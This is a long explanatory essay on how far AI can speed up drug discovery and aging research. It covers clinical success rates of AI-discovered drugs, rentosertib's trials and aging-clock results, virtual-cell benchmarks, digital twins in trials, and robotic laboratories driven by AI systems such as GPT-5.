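An AI system that only designs more molecules moves a company down the columns of the table, which achieves little if the underlying test is poor, however many molecules it produces. In Decoding Bio's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that feeding AI with data from poor biological models produces wrong answers faster. Amodei now has a related concern. According to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*, he predicts in a June 2026 essay that the flow of drug candidates will grow and warns that the systems for evaluating them may not keep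 up.

An AI system that better predicts results in humans raises the chance that each candidate entering human trials will succeed, which could save a great deal of human testing. At the 9% chance in the table's top row, a company needs about 25 candidates in human trials for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 17 at a 13% chance.

AI could plausibly improve prediction by combining weak tests. If four tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with human results and are uncorrelated with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.6 with human results. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, perhaps because all four use the same kind of mouse, the average reaches only 0.38. AI that combines very different kinds of evidence, such as cell experiments, human genetics and patients' records, could therefore improve prediction more than AI that analyses one kind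 more cleverly.

It is hard to know whether predictions have improved. Researchers can calculate a test's correlation with human results only from drugs they have tried in both the test and people. They would need about 250 such drugs to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence, and only around 1,000 drug molecules are approved across all diseases. The best available substitutes for drugs known to slow aging are heart disease and diabetes drugs whose trials counted deaths, but these may work by preventing one disease rather than by slowing aging. It might therefore take years to confirm that an AI system is very good at predicting which drugs slow aging.

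### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs. It covers the pipelines of biotechnology companies founded around AI, from which 75 molecules had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Most were still in trials. The table compares those that had finished with Norstella's industry-wide averages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the true rates are with such small samples.

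| Phase | Finished | Succeeded | Success rate | Plausible range | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% | 47% |
| Phase II | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% | 28% |

The Phase I result is probably more than luck, because even the bottom of its range is well above the industry average. The Phase II result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs being much better or much worse than others. One would expect this pattern if AI had improved molecules more than the choice of targets. Safety in Phase I depends mostly on chemistry, which AI can learn from thousands of earlier examples, while benefit in Phase II depends on choosing the right target.

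If AI-discovered drugs kept their Phase I success rate and matched the industry average afterwards, 12% of those entering human trials would win approval, up from 6.7%. That would save a lot of money. It would save less time, because Phase I failures happen earliest.

The comparison favors AI in several ways. Companies decide for themselves whether to call a drug AI-discovered, and they have an incentive to announce successes promptly and failures quietly. Some of the molecules act on targets that other drugs had already shown to be safe, and some are old drugs that AI matched to a new disease. The industry average also covers a different mix of diseases.

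Some later failures followed encouraging safety results. BenevolentAI reported in 2023 that its eczema cream was safe in a Phase II trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm an early sign of benefit.

By December 2026, no drug with both a target chosen by AI and a molecule designed by AI had won approval. A looser definition would include baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that BenevolentAI's software helped researchers identify as a possible COVID-19 treatment in early 2020. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022. Two years is fast, but the drug had already passed its safety trials, and COVID-19 patients recovered or died within weeks. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in Phase III in late 2025, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI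 drug because its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most advanced drug to meet the stricter definition. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that mostly affects older people and progressively scars the lungs. The two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, only slow the loss of lung function.

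Insilico's software picked out the enzyme TNIK, which helps drive scarring, or fibrosis. Aging influenced the choice from the start. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that the software linked TNIK to both fibrosis and six of the "hallmarks of aging", a standard list of the processes that go wrong in old cells and tissues. A second AI system then generated molecules to fit into a pocket of the enzyme and block it.

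Insilico's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) that they took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' account, gives 30 months from the start of the project to the first tests in people. Phase I, in 78 healthy volunteers, began in early 2022, and Phase III began in July 2026.

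| Stage | Rentosertib | Typical drug |
|---|---|---|
| Target to first human trial | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| First human trial to start of Phase III | About 4.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Phase III and regulatory review | Unknown | 4.6 years |

If the last stage lasts as long as usual, rentosertib will take about 11.6 years to go from target to approval, compared with 16 for a typical drug. That would be a substantial improvement, but far less than a tenfold speedup. Even if AI had found and tested the molecule in a day, the clinical stages would take about nine years.

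One success is also a poor guide to how fast AI usually works, and reported timelines depend on what companies count. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier claim of speed for a model that designed molecules to block an enzyme called DDR1. Critics objected that the model's designers already knew a lot about what would bind to the enzyme and did not count the time spent building the model.

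### The Phase IIa trial

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of rentosertib in patients. The Phase IIa trial, meaning a small, early Phase II trial, enrolled 71 patients in China and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on their standard drugs.

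The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in every group, but seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Four of the seven were also taking nintedanib.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 11 to 186 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116 to 76 ml). A gain is unusual in this disease, but the intervals are wide and overlap, and the 60 mg result was the best of three doses, so luck could explain much of the difference. A phase III trial should settle whether the drug helps the lungs.

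### Six aging clocks

In September 2026, Insilico and its academic partners published a second analysis of the same trial in *Nature Biotechnology*, this time looking for signs of slower aging. Of the 71 patients, 42 had agreed to let researchers study the proteins in their blood. Their average age was 67. The team measured 2,841 proteins at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks, then entered the results into six aging clocks that different groups had built.

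All six clocks estimated a lower biological age for the treated patients, while the placebo group changed little. The effect was clearest at week four. The clocks that estimate age in years showed reductions of 2.71 to 3.46 years in one of the dose groups. (News accounts disagree about which group. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, reports 60 mg once a day, while The Next Web reports 30 mg twice a day.) Some other clocks gave larger figures. The reductions stopped growing after week four, although many proteins kept changing until the end of the trial.

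The agreement between the clocks convinced Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, more than the size of the effect did. He told The Next Web that the six models share neither their features nor their training data. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one clock produced the result, but all six clocks used blood from the same 42 people, around ten in each group. If the treated patients happened to be healthier that month for unrelated reasons, every clock would register it. Similarly, in Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test that closely tracks the first adds little information about what happens in people.

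A larger problem is that every participant had pulmonary fibrosis, which causes inflammation and tissue damage that alter many of the proteins that also change with age. A drug that healed the lungs would make a patient's blood look younger even if it did nothing to aging elsewhere in the body. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate the two explanations. The timing seems to favour lung healing, since a three-year drop in estimated age within four weeks, followed by a plateau, looks more like inflammation subsiding than like a body growing steadily younger.

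Researchers could test this without waiting to see how long patients live. They could run the same clocks on patients before and after starting nintedanib, which treats the same disease in a different way. If the clocks' age estimates fell as far, lung healing would be the likelier explanation. They could also give rentosertib to older people with healthy lungs, though its effects on the liver would make that harder to justify. Either study would show whether the drug changes the clocks for reasons unrelated to lung disease, but not whether people whose estimates fall live longer.

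Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and co-chief executive and lead author on the analysis, does not claim to have proved that. In *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, a Wall Street Journal interview by Negrin Ochoa (2026), he called the idea that AI has brought a doubled lifespan close "absolute nonsense". He added that no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life. That is true of drugs aimed at aging itself, but it is too broad a claim about drugs in general, because statins lower death rates in people at high risk of heart disease.

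Zhavoronkov told the Journal that the largest reduction on any clock was six years, which he called very promising. He still expects to need a decade to prove that rentosertib slows aging, and that depends on regulators approving the drug. His company would profit from a shorter estimate, which makes this one more believable. A decade from the interview would be 2036, about 17 years after Insilico began the project. If he meant a decade from approval, and approval takes the typical time, the proof would come in about 2041.

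## Simulating cells and human bodies instead of experimenting on them

Zhavoronkov's estimate is long because people have to take rentosertib and then grow older. An accurate enough computer model of the human body would remove most of that wait, since a fast computer could simulate thirty years in an afternoon. Simulation could therefore shorten the fixed time in a project, which AI that only thinks faster cannot do.

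Researchers build such models in two ways. For a mechanistic model, they write the known reactions and movements of molecules as equations, which a computer solves step by step. For a learned model, they disturb many cells, measure what changes, and train an AI system to predict the measurements. In a 2022 essay, the biotechnology company Markov Bio argues that biologists have held medicine back by insisting on mechanisms that people can understand. It wants them to train models to predict and control living things, even if no one can follow the models' reasoning.

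### Solving the equations of a bacterium

The first model of a whole cell, published by Stanford researchers in 2012, covered *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 500 genes. The researchers modelled each key process separately and joined the models into a simulation of one cell cycle. According to *Ten future challenges for synthetic biology*, the simulation could predict how the bacterium would respond to the loss of a gene. For about 79% of the genes, it correctly predicted whether the bacterium needs the gene to survive.

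In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) added location to cell simulation by tracking where molecules are as well as how many there are. They simulated the life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that scientists had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Their model includes metabolism, DNA copying, RNA and protein production, membrane growth and cell division, but it does not follow individual atoms.

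*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the simulated cells' average division time was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes. The model also reproduced how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) a cell contains. Some of this agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the team used images of real cells to constrain growth and refined the model against experiments while developing it.

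Each run took four to six days, and the 50 runs together used 15,000 hours of graphics processor time, according to QCB, the University of Illinois centre behind the work. At six days, the simulation is about 80 times slower than the cell. Watching a real cell is a faster way to find out when it divides, but the simulation lets researchers see every process at once and run as many copies as they can pay for.

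At the same ratio, simulating ten years of this one cell's life would take more than 800 years. Faster chips and coarser models would help a lot, but a human cell has tens of thousands of times the volume of this one, and a human body has about 37 trillion cells.

Gaps in biological knowledge are harder to overcome than a shortage of computing power. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of the minimal bacterium's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. A later version of the model still contained 30 essential genes of unknown function, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. Nobody can write an equation for a protein without knowing what it does. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and use them differently in different tissues.

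### The simulator that replaced animal tests

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator in place of animal tests, but only for testing software that decides how much insulin a pump should give someone with type 1 diabetes. Groups at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova had built the simulator from about a dozen equations that describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. They used data from a study in which 204 healthy people ate a meal containing chemical tracers. They then created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who varied roughly as real patients do.

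Boris Kovatchev of the University of Virginia and his colleagues designed a dosing algorithm entirely on these virtual patients in less than six months, compared with years for animal trials. In 2008 and 2009, they tried it on 20 adults, who each spent one session in the clinic with the algorithm choosing their doses and another choosing their own under a doctor's supervision. The algorithm reduced episodes of low blood sugar at night from 23 to 5.

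The insulin pump simulator saved years, but it worked for reasons that mostly don't apply to aging. It had to predict one main quantity, blood glucose, which a sensor can measure every few minutes. Physiologists had studied the few organs that control it for decades. Insulin acts within hours, so researchers could catch a bad prediction by the next day. It was also an old drug whose effects doctors knew well. Someone simulating aging has to predict the failure of many organs, without agreement among researchers on what to measure, and may wait decades to discover a mistake. Even for insulin pumps, the simulator replaced animal experiments but not human trials.

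### How researchers train and score a virtual cell

A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. Most recent ones are trained on data, often from an experiment called Perturb-seq, in which researchers use a form of CRISPR to turn down one gene in each of many thousands of cells. They break the cells open and count the RNA copied from each gene, which shows how active the gene is. The model learns to predict gene activity after the change from the gene activity of undisturbed cells and the name of the gene that was turned down.

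Many developers first train their models on data from tens of millions of undisturbed cells, hoping the models will learn general rules about how genes work together, much as a language model learns grammar from ordinary text. Models trained this broadly are called foundation models.

To score a model, researchers hide some experiments from it and compare its predictions with the hidden results. The score means little without a baseline, a simple prediction made without AI. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models, including five foundation models, with baselines far too simple to describe a real cell.

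One of their tests concerned pairs of genes. Experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline was addition:

predicted change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

All seven deep learning models tested made substantially larger errors in predicting the effect of changing two genes together than a baseline that adds the effects of changing each gene alone, even though this baseline uses no data on pairs. Addition can't predict interactions, in which the combined effect differs from the sum. About 4% of the measured responses were interactions, and none of the models found them better than a second baseline, which predicted no change from undisturbed cells. This is a problem for aging research, which will probably need combinations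 of treatments.

The other test used single genes whose effects the models had never seen. Here the baselines were the average response to all the disturbances in the training data, and a linear model:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of gene activity, with a row for each gene measured and a column for each gene disturbed. G holds a short list of numbers describing each measured gene, and P holds one for each disturbed gene. W holds the weights that combine the two lists, and b is the average activity of each measured gene. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline.

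The best performer was a linear model that drew on disturbance experiments in a different cell line. Descriptions of genes learned from millions of undisturbed cells added little. This matters for aging research because researchers have far more measurements of people aging without intervention than of people whose aging someone has tried to change.

### Replies to the benchmark

Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but other studies found much the same. A Pfizer study by Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, describes a simple method that beat the best deep learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established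 models across ten datasets. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported similar results on four more datasets.

Defenders of deep learning mostly reply that the scores are flawed. Most genes barely respond to any single disturbance, so a model that always predicts the average gets most genes right but misses the few changes biologists care about. On scores that give those changes more weight, some foundation models beat the baselines. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* covers both sets of results and concludes that "the jury is still out". The defenders' argument is reasonable, but it also means researchers haven't yet agreed on what a good virtual cell should get right.

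### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, began an annual public contest in 2025 to measure progress. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first round, in which more than 300 teams made final predictions of how embryonic stem cells would respond when experimenters turned down particular genes. The contest had three scores:

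- whether each predicted response resembled the right experiment more than it resembled the others;
- whether the model picked out the genes that became more or less active;
- the average error across all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. Contestants also found they could raise the first score by exaggerating the size of their predictions, an example of Goodhart's law. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the company came 15th with a regression method from 1970. A separate prize for all-round performance went to Altos Labs, a company that studies aging and rejuvenation.

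The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had no disturbance data. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) describes this task as closer to what biologists need, since they can't easily experiment on many human cell types. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that its laboratory had won. It scored 0.44, while two independent researchers who used only public data scored 0.33, according to *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the results.

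The leading teams all looked up the effect of turning down the same gene in other cells and adjusted it. This was possible because public data from one leukaemia line already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. The contest therefore tested whether a model can adapt a known response to a new kind of cell, and the models made the responses too similar. When experimenters turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the ten best models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They also predicted too many changes. A typical disturbance significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

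### CellGemma

A stronger result followed within weeks, when Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania released CellGemma, a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles, on December 1, 2026. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team subtracted the average response from the training data so that the model had to learn what was particular to each cell and treatment. This directly addresses the weakness that the earlier benchmarks exposed.

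Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. It can evidently predict some effects of untried treatments, at least in a dish. For drugs that work in a way the model had never seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.56 with the measured changes in three datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.29 for the average response.

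The team also used CellGemma to choose compounds to test in the laboratory. Certain immune cells engineered to kill thyroid cancer need to find a protein called GPNMB on the tumour's surface, and some tumours make too little of it. CellGemma screened 15,000 compounds for ones that might raise GPNMB levels. In laboratory tests, some of the chosen compounds did so and helped the immune cells kill the cancer. But *CellGemma* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the compounds gave almost no extra benefit in one of the three cell lines.

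Screening of this kind can save months of laboratory work and make a good target easier to find, but it has a smaller effect on the whole timeline. Even if simulation replaced all the laboratory and animal work between finding a target and the first human trial, the typical time from target to approval would fall from 16 years to 10.5. Simulation would save more time by preventing failures in human trials, but it would have to predict what happens in patients, and predicting gene activity in a dish is only a step towards that.

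### What a simulation of aging would need

These benchmarks mostly cover one kind of cell at a time, a few days after a disturbance. Many of the cells come from tumour cell lines, which are odd material for studying aging because they divide without limit. A drug for aging acts on a body in which the liver, blood vessels, immune system and brain constantly affect one another. A model of separate cells leaves out these interactions, however accurate it is about each cell.

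The range of timescales also makes aging hard to simulate. Chemical reactions take nanoseconds and gene activity changes within seconds, as McCarty notes, while aging takes decades. Researchers could have a model predict one day ahead and repeat the step 3,650 times to cover ten years. But if each step overestimated the growth of some kind of damage by 0.1%, and nothing corrected the error, the final estimate would be 38 times too high. Living bodies do correct many disturbances, which would keep some of these errors small. But aging is partly the gradual failure of those corrections, so the model would have to predict that failure accurately.

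A model needs repeated measurements of the same people to learn how slow changes unfold. Most cell data are snapshots, because the usual methods destroy the cell. Researchers often compare people of different ages instead, but today's 80-year-olds grew up with different food, infections and medicine from today's 40-year-olds, and the frailest members of their generation have already died. The Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging has followed volunteers since 1958 and avoids much of this problem, though it has only a few thousand participants. UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010. It is now measuring proteins in their stored blood, including second samples taken from about 100,000 of them up to 15 years later. AI can analyse these data much faster than people can, but a 30-year follow-up of someone recruited in 2010 won't be available until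 2040.

### Chaos, complexity and AlphaFold

Amodei lists complexity as one of the limits on what intelligence can do, and this limit is severe in chaotic systems. If a small error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days. No AI system could predict decades in advance which cell in which person will become cancerous.

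Chaos, though, is a weak argument against simulating a drug's average effect, which is what an aging trial measures. Meteorologists can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Death rates in large populations are similarly regular, although nobody can say when a given person will die.

The complexity of living things is one reason to doubt that simulations can replace experiments. McCarty describes an experiment in which scientists deleted Akt1, a gene involved in growth and many other processes, from mice. About 40% died soon after birth, while the rest seemed normal, apparently because other proteins took over. A useful simulator wouldn't need to predict which mice would die, but it would need to predict the death rate, which the scientists learned by experiment.

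Optimists have a good reply in AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without simulating how it folds. Physicists had spent decades trying to simulate that folding. An AI system might likewise predict how long people will live on a drug without simulating the years in between. Biological complexity doesn't rule this out, so the main question is whether suitable training data exist.

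AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had deposited in a public archive since 1971, and from a huge number of protein sequences from different species. Positions in a protein that touch tend to change together over evolution, so the sequences contain strong hints about its shape. A contest held every two years since 1994 tested predictions against unpublished structures. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, compares the Virtual Cell Challenge with that contest, which ran for about 25 years before AlphaFold succeeded. On the same schedule, virtual cells would succeed around 2050, though AI now improves much faster than it did in the 1990s.

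AlphaFold was trained on known protein structures. For a model of aging drugs, the equivalent of one structure is one treatment with a known effect on how long people live. A trial with 20,000 patients provides a lot of information about the drug it tests but little about other drugs. Most drug trials are also too short to record many deaths, so human aging has nothing close to AlphaFold's training data.

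Data on cells will grow much faster than data on whole people. The Arc Institute calls data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell and plans more than a billion cell experiments to supply it. That makes a very good virtual cell plausible within the 5 to 10 years of Amodei's forecast. For whole people, the quickest new source of data may be old trials. Some large heart disease trials stored blood and recorded deaths, so researchers could train a model to link early changes in the blood to later survival. But they would have perhaps only dozens of treatments to learn from, hardly any of them designed to slow aging.

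### Digital twins in human trials

Drug companies already use a modest form of simulated patient called a digital twin. In a clinical trial, a digital twin is usually a forecast of how one participant would fare without the new treatment. A statistical model makes the forecast from the participant's condition at the start of the trial and the records of control patients in earlier trials. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted such a method from the company Unlearn for trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a score on a memory test.

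Every participant gets a twin, and the trial still assigns people to the drug or the placebo at random. Statisticians then use the twins' forecasts to remove differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug. If the forecasts have a correlation of R with the actual outcomes, the unexplained variance and the number of people needed for the same precision both fall by a fraction R². A company that starts with two equal groups can instead keep the treated group the same size and cut the control group by a fraction 2R²/(1 + R²).

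| Correlation between forecast and outcome | Fewer participants overall | Or fewer control patients only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 66% |

When Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie tested the method on data from an Alzheimer's trial, the correlations were between about 0.3 and 0.4. The reduction in participants is useful and fairly safe. Because participants are still assigned to groups at random, poor forecasts make the reduction smaller but don't make a useless drug look effective. Removing the control group completely would be much riskier, since patients in earlier trials may have been sicker or had worse care than those in the new trial.

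Digital twins would probably help less in a trial that counts deaths among healthy older people. Few such people die within five years, and chance plays a large part in which ones do, so forecasts of their deaths would be poor.

The treated patients are harder to replace because earlier records contain nobody who took the new drug, so a model trained on those records can't forecast its effect. Researchers could simulate the treated group only with a model of aging as reliable as the diabetes simulator is for insulin, and they would need long human trials to prove it was that reliable. Until then, twins mainly save recruitment time. If a trial needs two years to enrol its participants, cutting their number by 16% saves about four months but doesn't shorten a five-year follow-up.

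## Experiments run by robots and AI systems

Biologists have to run experiments and wait for the results because no simulator is good enough to replace living cells. In a few laboratories, robots now do the physical work and AI systems choose what to test. This can greatly increase the number of experiments a laboratory runs, but shortening each experiment is much harder.

### Why cell experiments take weeks

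McCarty argues that the physical work of experiments slows biology more than a shortage of thinking does. Before almost any experiment in molecular biology, researchers have to clone DNA. They copy the piece they want, paste it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into living cells, which multiply it. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process takes up to a week. Experiments on human cells add more waiting, because the cells divide only about once a day.

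Cost also limits how many ideas biologists can test. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA for each new design of that size costs about $300. Long pieces can also take weeks to arrive. *Vibe Coding Biology*, from the newsletter editlife, mentions a supplier that makes pieces of up to 50,000 letters from 28 cents a letter and delivers them within 25 business days.

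Other delays come from things nobody thought to check. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who ran a laboratory at the Crick Institute in London and became head of the research organisation FutureHouse. One of the laboratory's projects kept failing, and the team needed six months to discover that a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket in a cell culture well and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques concludes that a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. But a good AI system might have suggested the gasket as the cause in the first week, if someone had told it that the well had one.

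The objection holds for today's laboratories, but bench work can get faster. The New Biology, McCarty's podcast, describes how one company cut the price of sequencing a loop of DNA from $600 to $15. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes that one-step methods have replaced multi-step cloning over the past 15 years. McCarty also suggests growing DNA in a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as *E. coli*. This could save a day or two per experiment.

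A laboratory that takes a week per round of experiments could still complete about 500 rounds in ten years. McCarty's figures therefore imply that experiments cannot be instant, but that a great deal of cell research could fit within Amodei's timeframe.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results decide the next round. Each round has five steps:

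1. A statistical model predicts the result of every experiment the robots could run, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
2. The software chooses which experiments to run.
3. Robots mix the ingredients, move the samples and keep them at the right temperature.
4. Instruments measure the results, along with control samples whose results are already known.
5. The software adds the new data to the old and updates the model.

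A common rule for the second step gives each possible experiment a score:

score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

The number κ (kappa) sets how much weight the software gives to learning relative to getting a good result immediately. Suppose the model predicts that mixture A will yield 2.0 grams of protein per litre, give or take 0.1, and that mixture B will yield 1.8, give or take 0.5. The software picks A if κ is zero. If κ is one, it adds the full uncertainty to each prediction, so A scores 2.1, B scores 2.3, and it picks B. Even if B's yield is low, the result improves the model more than testing A would have.

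Robots usually work in batches, because a plastic plate with 384 small wells takes hardly longer to process than a single tube. But the software has to choose the whole batch before any results come in. Researchers usually learn more from a thousand experiments in ten rounds of 100 than from a thousand in one round, since each round can build on the last. The ten rounds take ten times as long, however. Large batches can therefore replace some successive rounds, but rarely all of them.

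### Adam and Eve

Ross King and colleagues in Britain built the first well-known robot scientists. In 2004 they tested an early version on yeast genes with known functions, so they could check its answers. Its strategy for choosing experiments did about as well as people's. The strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment next, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

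Its successor, Adam, searched for the yeast genes that make the enzymes behind certain chemical reactions. Biologists knew the reactions occurred but hadn't identified the genes. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew yeast strains that lacked them, and measured whether their growth changed. King's team reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The robot could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each one lasted up to five days because yeast takes that long to grow.

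Eve, which King's team described in 2015, searches for drugs. Ordinary screening tests every compound in a library. Eve tests some of them, learns which chemical features are associated with success, and then picks the most promising of the rest to test. It found that TNP-470, a compound developed to treat cancer, blocks an enzyme that a malaria parasite needs. Screening is only a small part of a drug's timeline, and eleven years later TNP-470 is still not a malaria treatment.

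### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

Adam and Eve could do only the kinds of experiment their builders had programmed. A general language model can also read papers, suggest new ingredients and explain its choices. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, researchers break open bacteria and use the machinery inside to make proteins without living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

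Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed 78 different mixtures for each plate, each repeated four times, and software checked that the robots could make them. The robots then dispensed the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed, which showed how much of the fluorescent test protein had been made. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds had serious design errors.

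The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the best published figure of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The saving is useful, but GPT-5 had a lot of help. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. Before the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, and the paper that reported the $698 record. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. The comparison also relies on the other laboratory's published figure for its own mixture. Nobody used the same robots to test mixtures chosen by people or by an ordinary statistical method, which would have been the best measure of what GPT-5 added. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of the record mixture's key ingredients before it saw the paper.

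In the first round, repeats of the same mixture differed by more than 40%, and GPT-5 listed this as a problem in its notes. The staff found that some solutions were too concentrated for the robots to dispense accurately and that others were forming solids. They changed the solutions by hand, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Staff also wrote the robots' instructions and loaded the materials. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators and covered only one protein and one system. The team also tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and the mixture produced detectable amounts of nine.

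Testing 36,000 mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would take 82 years. The project took six months, though any laboratory with plates and robots would get much of that speedup without AI. The six rounds of incubation took only about five days. Most of the remaining time went on design, preparation, repairs and waiting for machines, all of which better software and more robots could reduce. Work of this kind could therefore become many times faster before it reaches a biological limit.

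Each round takes longer when an experiment needs new DNA. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (2025), Singh and colleagues used AI and robots to improve two enzymes, making one of them 26 times as active at neutral pH. This took four rounds over four weeks and fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. A week per round is about as long as McCarty's figures imply, even though robots did the cloning.

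### Redesigning the proteins that reset cells

OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to extend healthy life, is much more directly related to aging. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can become almost any kind of cell. Researchers hope that a milder dose could make an old cell younger without changing its type. But the natural proteins usually convert fewer than one cell in a thousand, and can take three weeks or more.

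OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes a small language model that the company trained mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists used it to redesign two of the four Yamanaka factors, SOX2 and KLF4, and tested the designs on human skin cells. People did the bench work, so this was not a self-driving laboratory.

More than 30% of the new SOX2 designs switched on stem cell markers better than the natural protein did, while traditional screens usually have hit rates below 10%. On average, the designs differed from natural SOX2 in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. Nearly half of the KLF4 designs improved on the best SOX2 mixtures, whereas experts who had earlier changed KLF4 one amino acid at a time had one success in 19 attempts. The best combinations of SOX2 and KLF4 designs raised the markers more than fiftyfold.

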